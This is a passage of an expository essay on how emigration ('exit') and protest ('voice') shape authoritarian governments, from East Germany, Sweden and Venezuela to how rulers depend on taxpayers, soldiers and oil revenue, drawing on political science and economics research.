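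But if Anna leaves with thousands of others, her neighbors may realize that discontent is more widespread than they thought, and each may need one fewer companion to march. Ben then marches alone, Clara joins him, and David and Eva follow. The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds of this kind in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Emigration can also hurt a government directly by depriving it of workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

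### The ships to America

European rulers had long forbidden their subjects to leave, but in the nineteenth century most let them go freely, and some 30 million Europeans moved to the United States. Hirschman thought governments allowed this because many of the emigrants were actual or potential socialists, anarchists and reformers, who could no longer make trouble at home. He cites a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. New immigrants also tend to keep quiet at first, so he believed the migration reduced protest on both sides of the Atlantic.

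In the same decades, many of these European states gave more of their people the vote. Hirschman suggested that emigration contributed to this, because rulers could more safely share power once many of the most discontented had left. He wondered whether Greece, Portugal and Spain had also found it easier to become democracies in the 1970s because so many of their workers had gone to France and Germany.

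If he was right, emigration protected these states from revolution but also helped to make them less autocratic. He offered the idea as a conjecture, and had looked for historians who had considered it but found none. Industrialization, wars and the growth of trade unions also pushed governments to widen the vote, so the timing alone can't show how much emigration contributed.

### Ireland's plan and East Germany's wall

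In the 1950s the Irish government stopped seeing emigration as a convenience. Between 1956 and 1961 about 15 in every 1,000 residents left each year, mostly country people moving to British cities. The Irish had once called emigration a safety valve, but they came to compare their country to a hemophiliac bleeding to death. Emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, and in 1958 the government adopted an economic plan that brought in foreign capital and new industry. Far fewer people left in the 1960s. Hirschman leaves open whether the plan caused the decline, because the British economy was also running into trouble and had fewer jobs to offer.

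East Germany, the communist state founded in 1949 in the Soviet zone of occupation, was losing people even faster. In its early years about 250,000 people a year went to West Germany, many of them young and well educated. The government outlawed emigration in 1952 and fortified the border between the two states, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin, many of them by train. By the summer of 1961 some 2.7 million had left, about one in seven East Germans. On August 13 the government began to build the Berlin Wall, and emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year.

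Both governments were dependent, which gave them a reason to act but did not determine how. Irish ministers had to face voters and could hardly have stopped people from leaving when they had always been free to work in Britain. East Germany's leaders had no competitive elections to lose, and they had Soviet troops behind them. They had already needed those troops in June 1953, when tanks put down a national uprising that had begun as a strike by Berlin construction workers against higher work quotas. More than 300,000 people left that year alone, so exit and voice had risen together long before 1989.

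Hirschman thought that most small states avoid both emigration crises and closed borders by offering their citizens something they would miss, such as peace, a fair distribution of income or respect for human rights. Another attraction might be what he called "understood complexity", the pleasure of knowing one's way around a country's peculiar customs and quarrels. When he lived in Colombia, people explained puzzling events to him by saying that theirs was a very odd country, and clearly enjoyed understanding it. This knowledge is of no use abroad, so it creates loyalty without the state having to stop people from leaving.

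### Letting the critics go

For most of the 28 years after the Berlin Wall made exit much harder, East Germans did not become more vocal, even though people who cannot leave might be expected to speak up more. The secret police, the Stasi, made protest dangerous, and the government let a small number of people it wanted to be rid of leave.

*Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) argues that East Germany had a weaker opposition than Poland or Czechoslovakia partly because its critics could go to another German state. An East German novelist could find new readers in Hamburg, whereas a Polish dissident in exile lost her language and her audience. In November 1976 the East German government let the singer Wolf Biermann, a communist who criticized the party, travel to a concert in Cologne and then took away his citizenship. Many writers and artists signed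 a petition in protest, and some of them later moved west too. West Germany also paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners between 1963 and 1989.

The policy worked less well once the government used it on a larger scale. In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany helped it get two loans of about a billion marks each in return for concessions, including easier travel. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, also pressed for concessions. That September the government gave people with relatives abroad a legal right to apply for an exit visa. Applications rose from about 10,000 a year to 57,600 in 1984, as people found distant cousins in the West who made them eligible. Over two years, about 65,000 more people left than would have at the earlier rate. Officials hoped the departures would rid the country of criminals and opponents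 and settle the emigration question for good.

At first they seemed to have succeeded. In 1985, attempts to cross the border illegally fell by about 15 percent in the counties that had lost the most people, relative to other counties, and other political crimes fell by about 13 percent. But by 1987 border crimes were rising steeply in the same counties. Over the years after the reform, they increased there by more than twice their earlier average, relative to other counties. Petitions about exit visas also rose by about half on the same comparison. Stricter policing probably does not explain the rise in border crimes, because successful escapes became more common too.

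People who left gave their relatives a reason to follow and sometimes showed them how to get out. East Germans noticed that officials tended to release applicants who caused trouble. Some applicants resigned from party organizations, tied white ribbons to their car antennas or broke the law. Officials complained in a government report that each approved exit produced "one or two new applicants." The effect of emigration on ordinary crime is less certain. Crime fell by about 9 percent more in the high-emigration counties, but this difference disappears when crime is measured per remaining resident.

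In *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, Steinert and Dworschak (2022) found that protests began earlier in East German counties where the state had imprisoned more people for political reasons. Former prisoners told them that arrests broke up circles of friends and angered the friends who were not arrested. However, the Stasi may have made more arrests where it already expected trouble, and this is difficult to rule out completely.

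### Leaving and staying in 1989

Hungary, a communist ally where many East Germans spent their summer holidays, began taking down the fence on its border with Austria in May 1989. That month East German officials announced that almost 99 percent of voters had approved the official candidates in local elections. Church and opposition groups had watched the counting in many places and knew the figure was false. On September 11, Hungary officially let East Germans cross into Austria, and tens of thousands did so in the following weeks. Thousands of others climbed into the garden of the West German embassy in Prague and refused to leave until they could go west.

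In *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, the sociologist Carol Mueller argues that exit is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. The people in the embassy garden fit her description. They each had their own reasons for leaving, but by gathering in front of television cameras they also mounted a protest.

People in Leipzig had been meeting for years at Monday prayers for peace in the Nikolai Church, and that autumn they began to march through the city afterwards. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations between September 25 and December 18. Attendance figures are estimates, and those for the early weeks differ widely.

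| Monday | Marchers in Leipzig | What else happened that week |
|---|---|---|
| September 25 | 5,000 to 8,000 | The Prague embassy fills with refugees |
| October 2 | 10,000 to 20,000 | East Germany closes its border with Czechoslovakia |
| October 9 | About 70,000 | Police and troops are ready but do not attack |
| October 16 | About 120,000 | The party removes its leader, Erich Honecker |
| November 6 | More than 300,000 | The Berlin Wall opens |

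Some of the first marchers in East Germany chanted "We want out." Others answered "We're staying here," which alarmed the government more. Hirschman visited Leipzig and Dresden in 1992 to ask people what they had meant. Some had meant that they would stay even though they didn't like it, and others that the government would not get rid of them. In Dresden the slogan may have begun as a literal refusal to move when the police ordered a crowd to disperse. People who wanted to leave and people who wanted reform initially had little in common, and a Berlin newspaper reported in September 1989 that the two groups were marching separately.

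In his 1993 essay, Hirschman accepted the point made by the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack and others that exit and voice had reinforced each other in East Germany. One person leaving secretly weakens the opposition without alerting anyone, but when thousands leave in public, people who had been content to stay must ask themselves why they are staying. Many East Germans lost friends, nurses and colleagues within weeks. On October 2, 1989, the party newspaper declared that nobody should shed a tear for those who had gone, which offended many people who were grieving for them. Some of the new protesters had been loyal citizens who spoke up because they wanted to save the country.

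On November 9 the government tried the safety valve again, drawing up new travel rules to calm people down. Its spokesman, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly told a press conference that the rules applied immediately. Crowds went to the wall and the guards let them through. About 340,000 people moved west in 1989, and many more followed early the next year. East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990. Clark and colleagues think people had mistaken a dependent government for an autonomous one, but Hirschman's account also explains why people who didn't want to leave marched.

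### Did the departures cause the protests?

The timing in 1989 fits the claim that exit set off voice, but other things changed at the same time. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that he would not send tanks to save his allies, and Poland already had a non-communist prime minister. The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim therefore compared places within East Germany, which were all subject to the same Soviet policy.

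*Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003) uses records of emigration and protest in East German counties to test the idea that emigration has two opposite effects on protest. People who stay learn from departures that others are unhappy and that the government is losing control. But departures also break up the groups of friends and colleagues through which people organize. If the first effect is stronger when few people leave and the second when many do, protest should be greatest at a moderate level of emigration. Protest roughly followed this pattern, rising with emigration up to a point and then falling as more people left.

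Among the five neighbors, a moderate outflow lowers everyone's threshold for marching, and Ben is still there to march first. If the outflow is very large, Ben and Clara emigrate too, so David and Eva don't march, however unhappy they are.

Counties with worse housing or dirtier air may have produced both more emigrants and more protesters, so part of the rise in protest could reflect shared grievances. Grievances do not as easily explain why protest fell where emigration was highest. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) compares East Germany with Czechoslovakia, China, Poland and Hungary, and argues that where power is highly centralized and surveillance is tight, people need a trigger from outside the political system before they rise up together. In East Germany, mass emigration was that trigger because it gave scattered critics the same event to respond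 to. This suggests that emigration is most dangerous to governments that have otherwise kept people from learning what their neighbors think.

### Sweden's emigrants and those who stayed

About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. Trade unions and the Social Democratic Party developed in the same period. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) asked whether emigration helped these organizations grow. Comparing places with many and few emigrants would not answer the question, because a harsh local landlord might both drive people out and keep unions weak.

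The study uses frost as a cause of emigration that had nothing to do with local politics. Unusual frosts ruined Swedish harvests between 1864 and 1867 and set off the first great wave of departures. Almost all emigrants sailed from Gothenburg or Malmö, so a ruined farmer was more likely to leave if he lived near one of these ports. The first emigrants then sent home letters and prepaid tickets, and as many as half of later travelers used such tickets. The frosts could therefore affect a village's emigration for half a century.

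Frost may also change politics by making people poor, and a port may do so by bringing in trade and news. Karadja and Prawitz therefore used only the combination of the two. The invented figures below show emigrants per 1,000 residents in four groups of villages.

| | Few frosts | Many frosts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a port | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| Far from a port | 60 | 90 | 30 |

Frost adds 80 emigrants near a port and 30 far from one. If frost also adds 5 percentage points to union membership near a port and only 2 points far away, the method attributes the extra 3 points to the extra 50 emigrants. This is valid only if emigration is the only reason frost affected politics differently near Gothenburg and Malmö than farther away. Another reason might be that villages near a port could buy food more easily after a bad harvest. Karadja and Prawitz adjusted for distance to towns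 and to other trading ports, and the results hardly changed.

The working-paper version of *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018) estimates that in a municipality with twice as many emigrants, the share of people in unions or the Social Democratic Party was about 2.3 percentage points higher, enough to move an average municipality into the top tenth. It also estimates that with 10 percent more emigrants, the left-wing vote between 1911 and 1921 was 1.2 points higher and turnout was 0.8 points higher. More workers joined the general strike of 1909 where emigration had been higher. Municipalities with twice as many emigrants spent about 40 percent more than the average on welfare per person in 1919. Their spending was already higher in 1918, when rich residents could cast up to 40 votes each, so local elites may have made concessions before poorer people could outvote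 them.

Karadja and Prawitz could not narrow the explanation down to a single cause, but they think an important part of it was that people with relatives in America could take risks more safely. An employer could dismiss, evict and blacklist a union member, but this mattered less to a man who could emigrate. In 1906 more than a hundred workers left the company town of Ljusne after their employer, who owned every building in it, tried to suppress their union and their Social Democratic club. The news spread across the country and damaged his reputation. Unions in Stockholm taught English to members who might want to leave.

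The threat also worried landowners, who needed cheap labor. In 1904 parliament debated whether to help poor farmers buy plots large enough to live on, or only plots small enough that they would still have to work for others. A public commission appointed to find a way to stop the emigration reported in 1913, in 21 volumes. It recommended improving conditions instead of banning emigration.

The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom reanalyzed the data in *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2020), a comment on the study, and rejected its main result. He wrote that about 30 percent of Swedish emigrants were missing from the records, which can bias the estimates if the gaps are larger in some kinds of places than in others. He also argued that the study did not adjust properly for the direct effects of the weather. When he corrected either problem, the relationship between emigration and politics disappeared.

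Karadja and Prawitz replied that August in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* (2020). They reported two tests indicating that the missing emigrants did not bias their results, and said that Pettersson-Lidbom's own test contradicted his reasoning. He had compared only places that shared a weather station, which they thought discarded most of the useful variation. They showed that their results held under several less drastic adjustments.

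Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in a revised *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, added that the study ignored migration within Sweden and overstated its statistical certainty. The *Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022) published his comment later that year. The 2020 reply does not address these newer points. The point about certainty is serious because the study covers about 2,400 municipalities, but their frost measurements for 1864 to 1867 come from only 32 weather stations. Municipalities that share a station's measurements do not provide independent tests.

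If the pattern disappears when one compares only villages near the same station, there may be no effect, or the records may be too thin to show one. The size of the effect in Sweden is therefore uncertain. Independently of the statistics, the events in Ljusne and the arguments in parliament show that some employers and politicians felt threatened by emigration.

Emigration seems to have slowed political change in Italy after the financial crisis of 2008. In *Does Emigration Delay Political Change?* (2017), Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri found this effect in the municipalities that lost more people. Many of those who left were young and educated, the people most likely to have stood for office or voted for something new.

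### How autocrats decide who may leave

About four in five autocracies restrict their citizens' freedom to travel abroad in some way, compared with one in 25 democracies. In *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020), the political scientists Michael Miller and Margaret Peters argued that autocrats weigh several effects of emigration when choosing these restrictions. Emigration removes unhappy people and brings in money from abroad, but emigrants who live in a democracy may come to want one at home.

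Miller and Peters used half a century of migration data to predict how many people would leave each country, and where they would go, from its geography and its social and economic conditions. They used these predictions instead of actual emigration because a government's own policy affects how many people leave. Autocracies whose citizens tended to go to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted emigration more. Where many people were predicted to leave for work, autocrats were more likely to stay in power and restricted emigration less.

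Many rulers would like critics to leave and engineers to stay, but they can't always tell them apart. One solution is to let people apply for an exit visa but punish those who do. Suppose that leaving is worth 10 to a secret critic and 4 to a contented engineer who would earn more abroad. If applicants lose their jobs and endure months of questioning, a penalty equivalent to 6, the critic still applies and the engineer does not. If the penalty were only 2, both would apply. If it were 12, neither would, so the critic would stay and might cause trouble.

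*How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (2023), by Miller, Peters and Julian Michel, tests this idea on more than 20,000 pages of East German emigration files. Active opponents were more likely to get permission to leave but also more likely to suffer for applying. Officials approved pensioners more readily and professionals less readily. An authoritarian government learns little from an application about which policies are wrong, but it can identify people who might join a protest later. The weakness of this method, as East German officials discovered after 1984, is that people learn to act like opponents in order to get out.

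Restrictions on emigration become harder to maintain as life abroad improves. Horz and Marbach (2020), in *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, compared East German occupations whose prospects in West Germany changed by different amounts. When an occupation's prospects in the West improved, East Germany imprisoned more of its members for trying to cross the border. If the government had been unable to stop them from leaving, the same prospects would have given these workers more power over it.

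Other rulers open and close the border as they need to. In August 1994, after a riot on Havana's seafront, Fidel Castro announced that the Cuban coast guard would no longer stop people from leaving, and more than 30,000 set out for Florida on rafts and small boats. The government closed the border again a few weeks later, after the United States agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year.

### Money and ideas sent home

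After Anna emigrates, the money she sends home may weaken a bad government or protect it. If she sends her mother $200 a month, her mother no longer depends on the food parcel that the ruling party hands out before elections, and can vote as she likes. But her mother can also pay for a private doctor, so she has less reason to protest when the public clinic closes, and the government can spend the savings on the police.

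Researchers have found evidence for both effects. In *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012), Faisal Ahmed found that money from emigrants, like foreign aid, helped autocratic governments stay in power by letting them spend less on welfare and more on rewarding supporters. In *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (2018), however, Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright used surveys from eight African countries and found that people who received money from abroad were more likely to protest, mainly in areas where the opposition was already strong. The political effect of this money may therefore vary from town to town.

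Emigrants also send home opinions, which depend on where they live. Moldova, a small former Soviet republic, was unusually well suited to studying this. Few Moldovans worked abroad until a financial crisis spread from Russia in 1998, and then hundreds of thousands left. Some communities sent most of their emigrants to Italy and other western European countries, others to Russia. *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (2017), by Toman Barsbai and colleagues, compares how these communities voted in 2009, taking into account how they had voted before the emigration.

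In Moldova's 2009 elections, the Communist Party, which had governed since 2001, did worse in communities with more emigrants in western Europe. Emigration to Russia did not have this effect, as it should have if money sent home or the loss of young voters were the whole explanation. Families with more liberal views may have preferred Italy from the start, but the study adjusted for earlier voting, which makes this less likely to explain the result. The party narrowly lost power that year, and Barsbai and colleagues concluded that emigration had helped to bring it down.

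Ideas seem to have mattered less in Sweden than in Moldova. Karadja and Prawitz found that free churches and temperance lodges, two movements with strong American roots, did not grow more where emigration was higher. Moldovans could telephone their relatives abroad every week and, above all, could vote against their government.

### When a government can afford to lose people

Emigration is most likely to protect a government when people leave gradually and quietly, when those who leave would otherwise have led protests, and when the government does not need their work or taxes. Money sent home makes the loss easier to bear. All of this was true of much of the emigration from nineteenth-century Europe, though Swedish landowners lost workers they needed.

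A government is in more danger when people it needs leave suddenly and publicly, and when enough potential organizers stay. Emigration to democracies adds to the danger, at least where emigrants keep in touch with home. But these conditions lead to better government only if rulers cannot easily close the border or shoot at the people who stay. East Germany met most of the other conditions in 1953, 1961 and 1989, but by 1989 it could no longer count on Hungarian border guards or Soviet tanks.

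Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 set off the largest political emigration from the country in decades. Estimates of how many people left and stayed away range from about 650,000 to a million. Emil Kamalov and colleagues surveyed early emigrants in *Russia's 2022 Anti-War Exodus* (2022) and found that they were younger, better educated and more politically active than other Russians. If emigration acts as a safety valve by removing a government's likely opponents, these are the people who would have to leave. The government did little to stop them, and in August 2024 it sent the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to Germany in a prisoner exchange, against his stated wishes.

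The Russian government tried harder to keep people it needed. In March 2022, as programmers left in large numbers, it offered IT workers cheap mortgages and exemption from military service. A 2023 law bars men who have received a draft summons from leaving the country. Neither measure gave emigrants or those who stayed any say over the war. No mass protest movement followed the departures, but severe punishment for criticizing the war would have discouraged one anyway, and nobody can know how many people would have protested if the emigrants had stayed.

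Nearly 8 million people, more than a quarter of the population, have left Venezuela since about 2014 to escape hunger, inflation and repression. Nicolás Maduro's government lost critics and taxpayers, but it still had oil to sell, and money sent from abroad helped many families feed themselves. For years, emigration seemed to make his position safer.

Yet emigration also became a grievance for those who stayed. Before the presidential election of July 2024, the opposition leader María Corina Machado drew huge crowds by promising to reunite families. Only about 69,000 of the millions of Venezuelans abroad had been able to register to vote. Opposition volunteers collected tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, which showed her ally Edmundo González with about two-thirds of the vote. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results.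 The police arrested some 2,000 people in the protests that followed, and González fled to Spain in September. Maduro remained in power until American forces seized him in January 2026. The army's support had kept him there despite the loss of a quarter of the population and an election defeat.

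## Why have rulers depended on the people they rule?

Most rulers have needed more from their people than Nicolás Maduro did. They have needed work they could tax, soldiers, officials to carry out their orders, and political support, though not always from the same people. A king could rely on merchants for money and peasants' sons for his army without caring what either group thought of him.

### Taxable work

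If taxpayers leave, hide their income or work less, a ruler soon cannot pay his army. But he may be tempted to take as much as he can before they go. Clark and colleagues adapt their game to taxation to work out when he will resist doing so.

Suppose a merchant earns $1,000 a year and pays 20 percent of it in tax. If the king raises the tax to 50 percent, he gets $500 this year, but the merchant then moves her business abroad and pays him nothing after that. At 20 percent he would get $200 every year, which is better for him as long as a dollar next year is worth more than 60 cents to him today. A king who expects to lose his throne within months values next year's money less than that, so he takes the $500. A farmer with the same income who cannot move her land pays 50 percent under either king, because each can collect $500 from her every year.

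As a country develops, trade and manufacturing grow relative to farming, and more people own wealth they can move or hide. Clark and colleagues think this is why richer countries tend to have more representative governments. They cite Robert Bates and Donald Lien's account of seventeenth-century England, where wool producers, merchants and financiers could hide their wealth from the Crown. Kings who needed money for wars had to bargain with them, and after the revolution of 1688 Parliament controlled taxation. Mobile wealth only partly explains this, since Parliament had also defeated a king in a civil war.

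Such a bargain may leave most people out. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments looked after industries that relied on advanced technology and skilled people but preyed on the general population.

Even people who have leverage over a ruler have to worry about losing it. A king who depends on merchants may later discover silver and stop needing them. Merchants who foresee this will not invest, whatever he promises. Giving a parliament power over taxes makes his promises easier to believe, because the parliament may still be able to restrain him when he no longer needs the merchants.

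### Soldiers

A ruler whose subjects will not fight may lose his country to a neighbor. In the early twentieth century, when railways could move and supply armies of millions, governments needed more soldiers than ever before. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) examined whether ordinary people got anything in return. Across 20 countries from 1800 to 2013, they found that mobilizing a mass army for war raised the top income tax rate by about 15 to 17 percentage points. They found no evidence that giving all men the vote raised it.

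Taxes did not simply go up for everyone. These figures show the share of income that people at different levels paid in British taxes.

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| £1,000 | 5% | 17% | 32% |
| £10,000 | 8% | 43% | 68% |
| £50,000 | 8% | 51% | 91% |

In April 1917 Canada's finance minister still rejected the idea of an income tax. In May the government announced conscription, and unions responded by demanding the "conscription of wealth." The government introduced an income tax bill in July.

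Scheve and Stasavage argue that war led states to tax the rich more heavily because it changed people's view of what was fair, rather than because of soldiers' bargaining power. People came to believe that if the state required poor men to risk their lives, it should require rich men to give up their money. Scheve and Stasavage point out that the countries most desperate for revenue were not the ones that taxed the rich most.

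The need for soldiers also seems to have had more effect where people could vote. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's two main analyses, mobilization raised the top tax rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point elsewhere. In the other, the difference was much smaller and may have been due to chance. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where they lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

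Some governments gave political rights in return for military service. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to all men over 21, about 40 percent of whom had lacked it before the war, and to most women over 30. In September 1917 Canada gave the vote to soldiers' wives, mothers and sisters, who were likely to support conscription, and took it away from conscientious objectors and many immigrants from enemy countries. Prussia conscripted men throughout the nineteenth century, yet until 1918 its voting system gave a rich man's vote many times the weight of a laborer's.

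More accurate long-range weapons later made mass armies less useful. Scheve and Stasavage think this weakened the argument for taxing the rich to match the sacrifices of the poor, and top tax rates fell.

### Officials who carry out orders

A ruler cannot collect taxes or break up a demonstration by himself. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and made a right-wing politician, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the government. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and workers held a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

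*Comparing the Arab Revolts* (2011), by the political scientist Zoltan Barany, compares how six armies responded to the Arab uprisings of 2011. In Tunisia and Egypt, the army declined to save the ruler, who fell within weeks. The armies of Libya and Yemen split, and long conflicts followed. In Syria and Bahrain, most of the army stayed loyal and the ruler survived the uprising. This suggests that soldiers' obedience was decisive, but soldiers may also desert a ruler because they already expect him to fall.

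Bahrain's royal family had reduced its dependence on its own people by recruiting many of its police and soldiers abroad. These recruits had few ties to the crowds they faced, and Saudi troops came to support the family's forces.

### Political support

Every ruler needs enough people to prefer him to his rivals. A dictator may need only some generals and party bosses, while an elected politician needs a large share of the voters. If these supporters switch to a rival, the ruler loses office even if everyone keeps paying taxes and obeying the law.

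American women gained the vote in different states at different times, mostly between 1869 and 1920. The economist Grant Miller used these differences to study the effects of women's suffrage in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). After women could vote, local spending on public health rose by about a third, and deaths among children fell by 8 to 15 percent. Doctors already knew how better hygiene could prevent many of these deaths, so the main change was that politicians had more reason to act. In 1921 Congress also began to fund care for mothers and infants. It let the program lapse in 1929, after politicians had seen that women did not vote as a bloc.

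### The threat of revolt

Even people a ruler does not need may be able to overthrow him. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democratization on this threat in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their theory, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt only occasionally, such as when an economic crisis or a lost war has weakened the state. The elite can offer to share its wealth, but everyone knows it will stop sharing once the danger has passed.

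Suppose the poor get a chance to revolt once every ten years. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth but still leave each of them $30 a year better off, or $300 over the decade. The elite can afford to give each of them at most $100 in the year they could revolt, and would give nothing in the other nine, so the poor would rather revolt. But if the elite gives them the vote, they can set taxes and gain $40 each every year, or $400 over the decade. They accept the vote, and the elite avoids losing everything. If the elite could suppress the revolt for less than $400 per person, it would use soldiers instead.

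Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite extends the vote because voters keep their power after the threat of revolt has passed. They expect democracy to emerge most easily under moderate inequality. The poor have little reason to revolt where incomes are fairly equal, and the rich prefer to use force where incomes are very unequal because they have so much to lose.

A threat of revolt can influence even a ruler who would be glad to see people leave. But the chance to revolt soon passes, whereas an engineer who can easily find work abroad has some leverage every day. The ruler can use force against a revolt only if his soldiers obey him, so he depends on the army even if he needs nothing from the people revolting.

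Lord Grey, the prime minister who widened the British electorate in 1832, said he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the farm laborers' riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of his reform. But the reform gave the vote mostly to middle-class men, not to the laborers who had rioted. This fits Clark and colleagues' view that ruling elites bargain mainly with a middle class that can move its wealth.

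The tax evidence also fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that the rich resist democracy because the poor will vote to tax them. Scheve and Stasavage found that universal male suffrage did not raise top tax rates. Voters may have gained in other ways, as American mothers did from public health spending.

### Rulers who live on oil

Oil can reduce a ruler's need for all four kinds of help. He can sell oil instead of taxing people, and use the money to hire soldiers and officials and to buy political support with jobs and subsidies. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described such "rentier states" in a 1970 essay about Iran. Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that later writers summed up the idea by reversing an old slogan to "no representation without taxation."

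A ruler with oil still depends on some of the people he rules. In Iran in the autumn of 1978, striking oil workers cut production by more than two-thirds. The Shah left the country in January 1979, and the army brought down his government the following month by declaring itself neutral.

Clark and colleagues predict that the share of a government's revenue that comes from oil matters more than the amount. Suppose two governments each receive $10 billion a year from oil. One also collects $10 billion in taxes from people who could move their money abroad, and the other collects $90 billion. If each lost half of these taxes because people left, the first government's revenue would fall by a quarter and the second's by 45 percent. The second therefore has much more reason to keep these taxpayers happy, although both receive the same amount from oil.

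They also predict that oil protects dictatorships more than it undermines established democracies. A dictator with oil doesn't have to offer taxpayers a parliament in return for their money. But if a country already has a parliament, courts and free elections when the oil money arrives, its people can use them to control how the government spends the money. Britain, Canada, Norway and the United States all became democracies before oil brought their governments much money.

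Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested both ideas on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. Clark also helped to devise the game. They had few figures on government revenue, so they used income from oil and other resources as a share of the economy. They estimate that if this share rose by a tenth in a dictatorship like Saudi Arabia, from 35 to 38.5 percent, and stayed there, the country's chance of being a democracy ten years later would be less than half of what it would otherwise have been. In a dictatorship like Egypt, where the share averaged about 4 percent, a lasting rise of a tenth would reduce the chance by about 14 percent. They found no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

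### Does oil really keep dictators in power?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, started much of the statistical research on this question. It found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. This comparison cannot show that oil is the cause. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in their history or religion, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because nobody will invest in anything else.

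Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data from as far back as 1800, they found that countries did not become more authoritarian when they relied more on natural resources. In many of their analyses, resources even seemed to help democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of this period offers little evidence about rentier states. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

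Andersen and Ross also criticized comparing oil producers only with their own past. These countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more, so oil may still have slowed democratization in the countries that had it.

Someone who looks for a turning point after seeing the data may find one by chance. Andersen and Ross had a good reason to expect a change around 1980, and their result did not depend on the exact year, but they acknowledged that they could not prove nationalization caused the change. They also disagree with Clark and colleagues about what to measure. Oil can make up a large share of a poor country's income simply because the country produces little else, so Andersen and Ross prefer to measure the value of oil produced per resident.

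Smith and Waldner are more skeptical. They find that any such curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, while oil producers in Latin America became democracies. Even the Arabian evidence may be misleading, because researchers count small monarchies that survived with the help of oil but not similar ones that disappeared without it. Without oil, Qatar might have become part of a larger neighbor, and it would then not appear in the data.

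If oil money protects dictators, they should become weaker when it declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in many countries at the time, but after 15 years these countries' scores had risen about 9 points on a 100-point scale relative to the group's general trend. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests for democracy increased. This is some of the best evidence that rulers' dependence on their people matters, because it follows governments as they lose income that did not come from their people. But these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

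The newest evidence comes from Brazil, where a fixed formula gives towns a share of offshore oil income. Mayors cannot influence the formula, and the wells are too far out to affect most local economies directly. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, compared about 950 municipalities. Where the institutions that should restrain mayors were weak, oil money led to more public jobs, higher campaign spending and more reelected incumbents. A town cannot become a dictatorship, so this does not settle the argument about countries, but it suggests that Clark and colleagues' prediction about democracies needs a qualification, because elections are not enough if nobody can check how a politician spends the money.

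### Norway and Saudi Arabia

Norway produces more oil and gas per resident than Saudi Arabia, so the amount of oil cannot explain why one is a democracy and the other an absolute monarchy. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, and the country did not find large oil fields until 1969. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, quoted by Bhavnani and colleagues, argued that Norway's institutions "controlled the spread of rent-seeking behavior." Norway was also already rich enough that its government did not urgently need the oil money. It put much of the money into a savings fund and continued to tax its people heavily.

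Saudi Arabia discovered oil in 1938, six years after the kingdom was founded, when it had few national institutions. It has never elected a national parliament, and its citizens pay no income tax on their wages. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in new spending, including housing and 60,000 jobs in the ministry that runs the police. He could buy support and strengthen his security forces without asking taxpayers for money.

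The two countries differ in too many other ways for comparing them to prove that timing was decisive. A government can also start taxing its people without giving them a say. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it two years later, but did not offer an elected parliament in exchange.

### Why a need for labor can lead to serfdom

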